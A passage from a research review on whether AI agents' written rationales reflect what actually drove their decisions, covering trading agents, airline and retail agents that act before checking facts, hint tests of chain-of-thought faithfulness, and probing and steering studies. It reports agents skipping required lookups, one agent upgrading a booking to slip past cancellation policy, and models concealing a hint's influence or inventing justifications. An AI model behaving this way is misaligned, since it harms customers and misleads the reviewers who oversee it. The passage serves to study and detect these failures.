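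A reviewer can catch a reason like this without rerunning anything, by checking whether the logged inputs contain any valuation information. These examples don't show how common the problem is, because Zhu and colleagues quote only 14 rationales across the four conditions.

### When the text and the trades agree

Other studies give a more favourable picture of trading agents. Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, tested 21 models over 50 trading days between August and October 2025, using live prices and news. The agents divided simulated portfolios among 15 US shares and cash, and separately among contracts on Polymarket. To find out whether the agents were just guessing, the researchers recalculated the returns as if each portfolio had taken effect k days late:

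Δₖ = CR(k) − CR(0)

Here CR(0) is the cumulative return with the agent's actual timing, and CR(k) is the return with the delay. A delay should usually lower the return if the agents responded to current information, but should make no systematic difference if they chose at random.

On Polymarket, delays reduced returns by about 2%, which is some evidence that the agents' choices contained timely information. That information wasn't necessarily profitable, since 17 of the 21 models lost money there. With shares, a two-day delay improved returns by 0.03%, but longer delays reduced them.

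Part of the difference could also come from comparing different stretches of the market. As written, Yu and colleagues' formula for CR(k) leaves out k days at each end of the period, so with a 16-day delay it covers only 18 of the 50 days.

The delay test also can't identify which information the agents used. An agent that bought whatever had risen that morning would do worse with a delay, even if it attributed every purchase to the news. Yu and colleagues had another model label what the agents' reasoning mentioned, and news came up most often in both markets. They could have tested whether news was also the main influence by withholding it and rerunning the same decisions.

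Sometimes the agents' stated reasons fit their trades well. When the market fell sharply on 10 October, most agents moved money into cash, and several wrote that they did so to protect against volatility. This explanation is plausible and may well be true, but almost anyone could have guessed it from the price chart, so it fails the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed for self-knowledge.

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) measured this kind of agreement in a simulated market. They used 14 models, with 20 or 24 agents trading a single share over 20 rounds. The share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round and cash earned 5% interest, so the share was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14. In each round, an agent wrote its plans and insights, forecast the price and then placed its orders.

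Ouyang and Sui scored each text as 1 if it contained more words about buying than selling, −1 if it contained fewer, and 0 otherwise. They used regressions to test whether the scores predicted what the agents did next. A one-point increase in the score for plans went with a price forecast 0.404 higher and a chance of being a net buyer roughly 20 percentage points higher. For insights, the figures were 0.855 and about 17 percentage points. The links were far too strong to be chance, and Ouyang and Sui conclude that the text is "a primary, causal driver" of the agents' trading.

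The regressions support the more modest conclusion that an agent's written plans help predict its orders. But suppose an agent tends to buy whenever the price has just risen. It sees a rise, writes "I plan to buy because dividends are attractive", and buys. Over many rounds, its plans would predict its orders very well even if dividends had no effect on either.

A researcher could test whether an agent's plan influences its order by letting the agent write the plan, changing "buy" to "sell" before it places the order, and seeing whether the order changes. To test the stated reason as well, the researcher would change the dividend the agent cited and let it start again from the beginning. An agent could pass the first test and fail the second if it follows its plan but wrote the plan for a different reason.

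Ouyang and Sui varied the agents' instructions. Prompts that encouraged habits such as chasing rising prices produced larger price bubbles, and prompts that discouraged them produced smaller ones. The agents' written reasoning also changed. This is strong evidence that instructions affect trading, but it doesn't show that the reasoning caused the orders, because an instruction can change each separately.

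They also found that agents were more likely to sell when the price was above what the agents had paid, even when their price forecasts were the same. Human investors often do this too, and economists call it the disposition effect. If an agent says it sold because it expected the price to fall, its purchase price may have been a second, unstated cause.

The agents may instead have sold because the shares were overvalued. They received their first shares for free, and Ouyang and Sui counted the purchase price of those shares as 14, which was also their true value. For an agent that had bought no others, any price above the purchase price was therefore also above the true value, which is a good reason to sell. Setting the purchase price at 10 for some agents and 18 for others would separate the two explanations.

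### Selecting the evidence before writing the reason

Some developers try to make rationales more reliable by controlling when an agent writes them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making*, describe an agent called META that bets on whether a price will rise or fall. Several smaller agents each report on one technical indicator, such as the recent trend, and META retrieves past trades made in similar conditions. A language model then makes a decision based on the reports and past trades. It must select its evidence before writing the rationale, which Xu and colleagues say "enforces grounded reasoning".

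The prompt that Xu and colleagues published has the model fill in a form whose second field is the decision, followed by the model's confidence in it, the strongest signals, the lessons from past trades and the justification. The evidence therefore comes before the justification, as they intended, but after the decision. A language model writes from left to right, so unless it reasons before filling in the form, it commits to a direction before naming any evidence.

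Shkolnikov found that it can matter whether a reason exists before a model is asked to explain its choice. In a separate experiment, Gemma and Qwen were told to choose one of ten options secretly, but the choice was made at random when they were later asked to reveal it. Their explanations supported whichever option had come up, even though they had no earlier reason for choosing it. When the prompt had given them both a choice and a reason in advance, they reported that reason correctly.

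META's prompt makes this more likely because it forbids the model to stay out of the market. When the signals are mixed, the model must still pick a direction and justify it. If it would choose "up" in 52 of 100 runs and "down" in 48, it will cite supporting signals either way, and a reader who sees only one run won't know how close the decision was.

Moving the evidence to the top of the form would fix part of the problem, because the selected evidence would be in the context when the model wrote its decision and could influence it. If the model had to select from a numbered list of inputs, it also couldn't cite a report it had never received. But the model would have read all the inputs before selecting any, so it could lean towards "up" after the first report and then pick the signals that agreed.

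In a stricter design, the model would first select its evidence, and a fresh run would then make the decision after receiving only that evidence. The rejected reports could then affect the decision only by influencing the selection. The second run could still ignore the evidence and rely on what the model learned in training, especially if its input identified the asset being traded.

Xu and colleagues tested META with some of its inputs removed. Without its memory of past trades, its accuracy on Nasdaq-100 futures fell from 62% to 40%. Removing the trend indicator reduced accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points on average, and removing any other single indicator had a smaller effect. These results suggest that the inputs are useful overall, but the tests didn't check whether the evidence cited for a particular decision had influenced it.

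Researchers could test whether META's citations are informative by removing the signals it cited for a decision, rerunning the decision many times, and repeating this with an equal number of signals it had not cited. If they are, removing the cited signals should change the decision more often.

META also writes a short reflection after each trade on the key factors behind the outcome and the lessons for next time. It stores these reflections and retrieves them when similar conditions return. An explanation that the model made up after one trade can therefore become evidence for a later one. It will then pass the timing check, because it was in the context before the new decision.

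## Tool-using agents that act before checking

An agent that issues refunds or changes bookings usually has to look up the facts it needs, one tool call at a time. The log of those calls shows which facts it had when it acted. In tests, agents often act before looking up all the facts needed to justify the action, even when the action turns out to be correct.

### The facts behind a refund

An agent can correctly refund a duplicate charge without checking it first, as an earlier example showed. Before refunding the charge, C2, the agent should check that it is a duplicate, that it still qualifies for a refund, and how much it was for. If the agent skips these checks, company policy may still permit the refund, and the payment system may still report success.

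Lin and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeActBench to detect such cases. Under their rule, an action has support only if the agent established every required fact beforehand:

Supported(a) ⇔ every r in R(a) is established before a

Here a is the action and R(a) is the set of facts it requires. The agent can establish a fact from the task description or an earlier tool result, but the information must be current and concern the right entity (C2, not another charge for the same amount). An outdated record of C2 can't establish that it still qualifies.

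An action may also depend on the result of the previous one. If a refund returns the reference number R42 and the agent has to quote it in a message to the customer, the agent must wait for the refund and use the number it returned. Ordinary software checks these requirements from the log, without reading the model's reasoning. It accepts any order of lookups that establishes each fact before the action that needs it.

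The benchmark has 656 cases in six fields, including customer service, healthcare and smart-home control. In 86 of them, the agent only judges whether a proposed action should go ahead. In the rest, it has to investigate and then take no action (175 cases), one action (131) or several connected actions (264). Lin and colleagues tested five models in two harnesses each and ran every case three times. One harness was designed for the model, such as Claude Code for Claude Opus 5, and the other was the same for all five.

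### How often agents act too early

The single-action cases test the rule most directly. In 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs where the agent tried to act, depending on the configuration, it did so before completing the required investigation. When it completed the investigation first, it usually succeeded.

| Model | Acted too early (own harness) | Succeeded after full investigation (own harness) | Acted too early (shared harness) | Succeeded after full investigation (shared harness) |
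|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.8% | 100.0% | 43.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.8% | 97.2% | 50.4% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.9% | 100.0% | 39.1% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.3% | 97.5% | 37.0% | 98.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 97.7% | 46.3% | 93.2% |

Some of the few failures that followed a full investigation were simple slips. In one case, GPT-5.6 looked up everything it needed to submit a bibliography, including the identifier "cites_filtered_v3", but then submitted "cset_filtered_61" instead.

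The standard for a full investigation is strict. Single-action cases required between six and seven lookups on average, and an agent that missed even one was counted as acting too early. An agent that makes six lookups out of seven has been careless, but it has still done most of the required investigation. The software seems to apply the standard accurately. When members of the research team reviewed 300 actions, they disagreed with its verdict on only five.

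A lower rate of early action isn't always an improvement. GLM acted too early much less often in the shared harness than in its own, but it also took no action in 37% of the single-action cases, compared with 1% in its own. Its overall success rate barely changed.

The agents may have investigated fully only in the easier cases, so their high success rates after a full investigation don't show that more checking would fix the problem. Lin and colleagues tested the effect of checking more directly by making agents list their open questions, look up the answers, and cite them before submitting an action. Success on single actions rose from 52.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.6, from 58.8% to 78.6% for Qwen, and from 60.3% to 66.4% for Claude, but fell from 32.1% to 27.5% for GLM. In the most complex workflows, the same procedure cut Claude's success from 65.9% to 39.4% and GPT-5.6's from 64.4% to 32.6%,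 though some of GPT-5.6's runs failed to finish.

Agents are much better at judging an action when someone else has gathered the evidence. Lin and colleagues gave three configurations all the evidence and a valid proposed action for 100 of the single-action cases, and the configurations correctly approved 95% to 99% of the actions. When the same configurations had to investigate and act themselves, they succeeded in only 28% to 52% of those cases. Part of this gap probably comes from having to work out the details of the action. The gaps were much smaller in another comparison, where the agents always received a proposed action and sometimes had to find the evidence.

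### Acting when a record is missing

To test whether agents respond to what they look up, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 single-action cases. They used DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen in their own harnesses. The share of runs in which the agent acted fell by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, so the record often made a difference. But the agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs without it. In 22 of the cases, the researchers also changed a record so that it ruled the action out, and the share of runs in which the agent acted fell by 54.5 to 70.0 points.

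In 66 runs, the agents acted even though the record was missing. In 65 of these, they at some point called the tool that should have supplied it, but they may not have known the record was missing, since they could have called the tool for something else or only after acting.

The researchers then kept the record unavailable and changed what else the agent was told. The table shows how many of the 43 runs ended in an action.

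| What the agent was told | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| A warning that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| The relevant tool responses, collected in one package | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| The requester's claim that the record had been checked and was satisfactory | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The requester's claim had by far the largest effect. It made the agents much less likely to act, even though it gave them an excuse to skip the check. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents respond more to a conflicting claim than to missing evidence alone. A model trained to resist manipulation might treat it as a warning sign when a requester vouches for a record that the model's own tools could not supply, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

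Lin and colleagues stress that their benchmark measures observable support, not what the model relied on internally. An agent would still pass if it looked up every fact about C2 but issued the refund only because the customer asked. It may even have decided on the refund before its first lookup.

The missing-record experiment comes closer to testing whether the agent's decisions depended on the records, though it has the usual limits of removing evidence. It shows that the records influenced many of the decisions, but one run per case without the record is not enough to establish whether the record influenced a particular decision.

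### Skipped checks that do no visible harm

Many benchmarks score an agent by the final state of a database, so they would give full marks for the refund on C2. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) measured how often such scoring hides a skipped check, using a simulated airline whose agents must follow a written policy.

In one example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation and says they made it that morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, so the agent should look up the booking time. In several runs, the agent cancelled without looking it up. The customer was telling the truth, so the database ended up in the correct state.

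Rabinovich and colleagues found these cases automatically using guard code, which a language model writes from the airline's policy to check whether an action is allowed. They ran the guard code for every change the agent had made to the database and noted which facts the code looked up. They counted a near miss if the agent had not obtained all of those facts, from the same tool or an equivalent one, before making the change.

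Six models each attempted 50 tasks four times. In 8.4% to 17.3% of the runs in which the agent changed something, it skipped a check but still ended with the correct result. Most often, the agent moved a customer to a new flight without confirming that the flight was available.

These rates depend on the quality of the detection software. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, and a version written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched all of those labels. A version written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near miss, but more than half of its detections were false alarms. Rabinovich and colleagues used the Claude version for their main results.

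Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, counted individual changes instead of whole runs. GPT-5.4 made 33.8% of its changes without first doing a required lookup, compared with 18.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a second model reviewed each change before it took effect, the rate fell to 4.2% for Sonnet but only to 29.1% for GPT-5.4. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports the same problem beyond airline tasks. In successful runs, a standard agent skipped a required lookup before 25.4% of its changes in an airline test and 47.6% in a retail test.

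A correct final state can also hide what looks like a deliberate workaround. *Soteria* (2026) describes a run in which a customer asked GPT-5.4-mini to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, a workaround the policy does not permit. It also never checked whether the customer had already flown any of the flights. The benchmark gave the agent full credit because the expected result included both cancellations.

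In other cases, unchecked actions cause harm. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that, in an airline test, 78% of a low-cost agent's observed failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error. Such failures include acting on a customer's claim without verifying it.

In an example from Rabinovich and colleagues, a patient books a clinic appointment, supplies a customer number and mentions being a Gold member, which affects the price. Nearly every agent calculated the payment without looking up the membership. In SafeActBench, by contrast, a requester's claim made agents more cautious. The results probably differ because the SafeActBench agents could not obtain the record that the requester vouched for, whereas nothing in the clinic conversation cast doubt on the patient's claim.

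If the clinic's agent explained that it gave a discount because the patient was a Gold member, it might be reporting its reason faithfully. The patient had told the agent this, and the statement probably did determine the price. But the statement is weak evidence, because anyone can claim to be a Gold member.

### Contrary evidence that arrives too late

A reviewer may find a record in the log that contradicts what an agent told a customer, and conclude that the agent ignored the evidence. That is a fair criticism only if the agent saw the record before it spoke. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, planted false facts in simulated airline and retail systems and determined three times in each run:

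- T_F, when the false fact reaches the agent
- T_E, when evidence that contradicts it reaches the agent
- T_S, when the agent first uses the fact in question, correctly or not, in a message or an action

The contrary evidence comes in time if T_E is earlier than T_S. It must also be enough to contradict the false fact. For example, a list of a product's versions can't expose an error in a customer's order until the agent knows which version the customer ordered.

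In one test by He and colleagues, a customer asks an agent to change a flight. The researchers block the change but have the tool report success. The agent could discover the problem by reopening the reservation, which still shows the old flight. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has been changed and only then reopens the reservation. In another, it reopens the reservation first and still makes the same false statement. Both logs contain the false statement and the record that contradicts it, but only in the second run had the agent seen that record before making the statement.

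He and colleagues analysed 141 runs of this test with five models. In 101 of them, the agent adopted the false fact, meaning that it treated the change as complete. The agent never saw the contrary evidence in 57 of those 101 runs. It saw the evidence before first using the false fact in 17 runs, and only afterwards in the other 27. The claim that agents relied on a false fact despite contrary evidence in front of them is therefore true of only 17 of the 101 runs.

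To calculate a rate, a reviewer also has to count the runs in which the agent saw the evidence in time and avoided the error. The agents saw the evidence in time in 57 runs and adopted the false fact in 17 of them, or 30%. They adopted the false fact in all 84 runs where the evidence came late or never. The table compares this test with three others, in which He and colleagues altered a detail in a record that the agent read.

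| False fact | Adopted when contrary evidence came in time | Adopted when it came late or never |
|---|---|---|
| The flight change succeeded | 17 of 57 | 84 of 84 |
| Wrong option for an ordered item | 15 of 25 | 32 of 33 |
| Wrong type of payment | 89 of 150 | No such runs |
| Wrong return date | 149 of 149 | No such runs |

In the return-date test, the false date put the return flight before the outbound one. The same tool result showed both dates, so the agents always had the contrary evidence before they acted. They still used the false date in every run, but they may not have noticed the contradiction.

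The timing also distinguishes models that fail to check from models that check but proceed anyway. In the flight-change test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted the false fact in all 30 of its runs, but it never saw the contrary evidence, so these runs don't show how it would have responded to it. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the false fact only once.

These comparisons are not controlled experiments, because the agents decided when to look. He et al. therefore ran two paired tests. The first test removed a cue that encouraged agents to reopen the reservation. The number of runs in which the evidence came in time fell from 54 of 115 to zero, and the number in which the agent adopted the false fact rose from 76 to 115. The second changed the stored reservation to agree with the false report, and adoption rose from 47 of 56 runs to all 56. This suggests that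 the content of the record, not just the act of reopening it, had prevented some errors.

The agent's final message can mislead a reviewer about what went wrong. In 26 of the 27 flight-change runs where the evidence came after the first use, the agent no longer stood by its false statement at the end. It still stood by the statement in 14 of the 17 runs where the evidence came before the first use. A reviewer who read only the final messages would therefore miss most of the late discoveries. A correction at the end also doesn't undo anything the customer did in the meantime.

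Finding the step where an agent first relied on a false fact takes careful reading. When three human reviewers each identified such a step in a run, they all chose the same one in 84 of 86 cases. The best automated method that He and colleagues tested found the exact step in only 45 of 88 cases.

### Calling a tool and ignoring the result

An agent can also call the right tool in time and then answer from memory. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested this with 750 questions about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, all of which required a tool. The tools returned invented values that differed from what a model would probably remember. For instance, a tool might give a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180.

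Because this is a substitution test, an answer of $247.83 almost certainly came from the tool. But a trading agent could report the price correctly and still buy the share for an unrelated reason.

The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, used the tool's result properly on 86.3% of the questions. It failed to call the tool on 11.8% and ignored the result on 1.7%. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B skipped the tool more often than it ignored the result. Llama-3.1-8B ignored the result on 30.4% of the questions.

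The prompts strongly encouraged the models to use the tool's results. The finance prompt, for example, included an instruction in capitals to treat the tool's value as the truth and never replace it with a remembered one. The models might ignore results more often without such an instruction.

Models ignored tool results most often in finance, with a median rate of 12.2% across 17 models, compared with 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered prices and ratios may compete with the tool's values. Both rates come from a simple rule that checks whether the expected value appears in the answer. The rule can miss a correct answer in a different format, so the true rate in finance may be lower than 12.2%. Soni also had two language models label the answers, and the three sets of labels agreed least on finance.

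The prompts also told models to name the tool in their answers, as in "Per get_quote, NVDA's P/E ratio is 42.3". Two small models that Soni left out of the ranking sometimes wrote answers in this style, with plausible values, when the log contained no valid tool call. A software problem may have lost one model's calls, but it is clearer from the log that the other model, glm-4-9b, made none.

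## Decisions formed before the written reasoning

A log shows when each record reached an agent, but not when the agent settled on its action. The chain of thought doesn't show this either, because it comes before the action but may come after the decision. In 2026, several teams tried to find out when models decide, and their results seem to conflict, partly because "decided" can mean different things.

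### Three meanings of "decided"

Suppose a researcher examines the trading agent at 10:00, when it has read the company filing but not yet written any reasoning. The claim that it has already decided to buy could mean any of the following:

- **Predictable:** someone who examines the agent's activations at 10:00 can tell, better than chance, that it will buy.
- **Causal:** something in those activations pushes the agent towards buying, so changing it would make the purchase less likely.
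- **Settled:** nothing the agent writes from then on will change the choice.

An outcome can be predictable without being settled. A teacher who asks a good pupil to multiply 17 by 24 can predict the answer, 408, but the pupil still has to work it out, and a mistake would change the answer. A state can also influence an outcome without settling it. A manager who leans towards a candidate before the interview is more likely to hire him, but a terrible interview could change her mind. Conversely, a choice might already be settled in a form that a probe fails to detect.

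### Hint tests

The best-known experiments in this area add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's supposed opinion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, researchers check its reasoning for an acknowledgment that the hint played a part.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models followed cues in their prompts without mentioning them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

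Young tested 12 mostly newer open models on 498 questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer a written hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second method searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to three other models.

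| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The results of the two methods differ most for the professor's opinion. The keyword search counted any mention of it, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. A model can mention the opinion and then present the answer as its own conclusion, which the keyword search would count but Claude might not.

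These rates don't show that models have become more open since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's test, almost twice Chen's figure, but Young's hints were more explicit and his judge probably applied a looser standard. He also ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the switches may be ordinary variation, in which case the model had no influence to acknowledge.

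Keywords referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, but the models had been told only to select an answer, so they had little reason to discuss the hint in their final answers. Still, a reviewer who reads only the final answer would miss most of the admissions. Reviewers of the leading commercial models often have to rely on a summary of the reasoning, which could also omit the admissions.

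A model that follows a hint without mentioning it hasn't necessarily decided before reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) point out in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a hint can also influence the answer through the written reasoning. A professor's opinion that the answer is B might lead a model to think of a fact that favours B, and then to choose B because of that fact. They took cases in which small models had followed a hint without mentioning it and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning text had affected those answers.

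They also argue that many omissions are just incomplete explanations. When they sampled repeatedly, the chance that at least one of 16 reasoning texts mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model. But a model that mentioned him in only one of every eight texts would reach 88% on that measure, and a reviewer usually has just one text to read. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra samples made little difference.

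### Predicting whether a hint will work

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) combined hint tests with probes. Mirtaheri and Belkin compared each model's answers with and without a hint and sorted the responses into three main groups. Responses were "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted answer, "resistant" if it kept its own, and "aligned" if it would have given the hinted answer anyway. They then excluded responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint.

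Probes trained to pick out the motivated cases before the model had written anything had average scores of 0.65 to 0.82 across three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. These scores use the same ranking scale as the earlier citation checks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The early probes separated motivated from aligned cases about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the full reasoning. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

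The early result shows that the outcome was partly predictable, but not that the model had already chosen its answer. A model is probably more likely to follow a hint when it is uncertain about the answer, so a probe that detected only uncertainty could predict many of the switches. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed.

They also trained a probe to identify which option the hint had suggested. In one test with Qwen3-8B, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell in the middle to near the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But a probe at the end could usually identify the hinted option even when the model had not followed the hint, so the probe's success doesn't necessarily mean that the hint influenced the answer.

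### Steering as a causal test

Researchers can test whether a pattern in the activations is causal by changing it, a technique known as steering. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied it to the choice between calling a tool and not calling one. They recorded a model's activations just before it began reasoning, averaged them separately for cases that ended with and without a tool call, and subtracted one average from the other:

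v = μ(tool) − μ(no tool)

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's normal activation, h′ is the altered one, and α sets the strength of the change. A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away from doing so.

Before the models wrote any reasoning, a probe could predict their choices with scores above 0.90 for both Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on both sets of tasks. These scores may partly reflect how obvious the right choice was. Some prompts offered no tools and others offered only irrelevant ones, so someone reading the prompt could often have predicted the choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not compare their probe with a classifier that used only the text.

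Steering provides stronger evidence. The table shows how many decisions it reversed at the strongest setting, with 100 cases for each figure.

| Model and tasks | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%. Steering with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect.

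When steering changed the decision, the reasoning often justified the new choice. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so.

Two other models classified how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on 161 cases in which steering had induced a tool call, and in 156 of them the model had either invented support for the call or dismissed a reason against it. This resembles people explaining a choice they never made. But of the 88 cases they agreed on in which steering had prevented a call, only four involved invented support. In these cases the model more often hesitated at length or changed direction partway through. The tasks probably explain part of this difference, since a model has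 to invent something to justify an unsuitable tool but can justify inaction by asking for more information.

Esakkiraja and colleagues took the vector from activations before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model wrote. If the model then calls the tool, this suggests that the steering worked, but it doesn't show that the model had decided before it started reasoning. A better test of an early decision would steer the model only at the last step before the reasoning.

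### Early answers that can still change

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small models on yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. On most tasks, a probe applied just before the model began reasoning predicted its answer with a score above 0.9. Steering along the probe's direction reversed many answers, and more often than steering equally strongly in random directions. To defend one steered answer, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other models gave correct premises and then a conclusion that contradicted them.

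Cox and colleagues also kept steering the models throughout the reasoning and the answer, and they acknowledge that this steering may have directly influenced the final words. Their other tests therefore give clearer evidence about timing. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers, so the models could usually reach the same answer without the reasoning.

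The models Cox and colleagues tested had an answer before they reasoned, but flawed reasoning could still change it. When the reasoning was replaced with a similar text containing a mistake, the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers about anachronisms. Replacing it with dots changed only 2% to 14% of those answers.

The results were different for GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason at length. Its answers were harder to predict on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even there. The experiment therefore found no sign that the pattern that predicted its answers about anachronisms also caused them, though a different method of steering might have.

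### When the rest of the reasoning stops mattering

To find when an answer becomes settled, researchers can cut off the reasoning after each sentence and force the model to answer. The forced answers in the forecasting tests came before any reasoning, but Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this throughout the text. They looked for the sentence that caused the largest rise in confidence:

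i* = the i that maximizes pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

Here pᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer after i sentences, and i* is the sentence called the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS-20B's answers to maths problems, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model seemed to reach its answer suddenly. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning for GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the task, but often after only 13% to 23% for Gemma 4 26B. After the boundary, the models often kept checking and questioning the answer, but this had little effect on it.

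Scalena and colleagues then altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on hard maths problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. When they altered half the numbers, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs respectively. The comparison is slightly uneven because the model could still read the intact earlier reasoning when only the later numbers were altered. Altering half the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the later text could still influence the model, although it rarely did so as originally written.

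Scalena and colleagues left out cases in which the model was correct without any reasoning and cases in which reasoning added little confidence. Their figures therefore show when models settle on an answer in cases where reasoning helps, not how often models answer before reasoning at all.

### Choices that become readable late

A probe that predicts the final answer may only be detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with logic puzzles in which a model considers several named candidates. A probe identified the answer 18.2% of the time, no better than chance, sixteen tokens (pieces of text) before Qwen3.5-4B first wrote the answer in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before.

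Just before the model named a wrong candidate, one probe identified the name about to appear 96.6% of the time, while another identified the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. If the probe for the final answer succeeds only when the model is about to write that answer, it reveals little about when the model decided.

In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The next name the model wrote changed to match in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they changed nothing. Because their attempt to steer the final answer failed, they draw no conclusion about what caused that answer.

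Han and colleagues also found the opposite pattern. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice exam questions, a probe could identify the model's final answer well before the model mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe's output matched the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5% of the time, so the probe was detecting the model's choice rather than solving the question.

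In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision with a score of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 for a classifier that used only the text. The probe's score was still between 0.64 and 0.68 three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

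By the end of its reasoning, the model was about to write its decision and may already have stated it. The score of 0.976 could therefore partly reflect the next word, as in the logic puzzles. The low scores earlier are more informative, though the test used short reconstructed conversations. With full conversations, the probe found a modest early signal that the text alone didn't explain.

Mendi and Bent also cut the reasoning short, which changed many decisions. Replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more, so part of the effect came from disrupting the format rather than from removing content. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought the decisions closer to the originals than filler alone, so its content had a modest influence.

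### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that some tasks need written reasoning and others don't. The table compares how well models did without written reasoning and how readable their choices were before they wrote any.

| Task | Performance without reasoning | Readability of the choice beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms (Cox and colleagues) | 73% to 87% correct | 0.99 to 1.00 |
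| Logical deduction (Cox and colleagues) | 62% to 78% correct | 0.69 to 0.88 |
| Joining a conversation (Mendi and Bent) | Spoke at almost every opportunity | 0.66 (0.63 from the text alone) |
| Logic puzzles (Han and colleagues) | No better than chance for Llama-3.1-8B | No better than chance for Qwen3.5-4B |

If a model can't solve a puzzle without writing out the steps, it has no answer for a probe to find beforehand. The smallest Gemma model was an exception on logical deduction. Reasoning didn't help it, yet its answers were still hard to predict, perhaps because it was often guessing.

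The choice of model also affects when a decision becomes readable, but it doesn't explain all the variation. Qwen3-8B's answers to exam questions were readable early in its reasoning, while its decisions about whether to speak became readable only at the end. Models trained to reason can also decide early, as both models in the tool-calling study did. But training can change the timing. After Mendi and Bent trained Qwen3-8B to decide without reasoning, a probe could predict its decision almost perfectly (0.997) as soon as the model had read the conversation.

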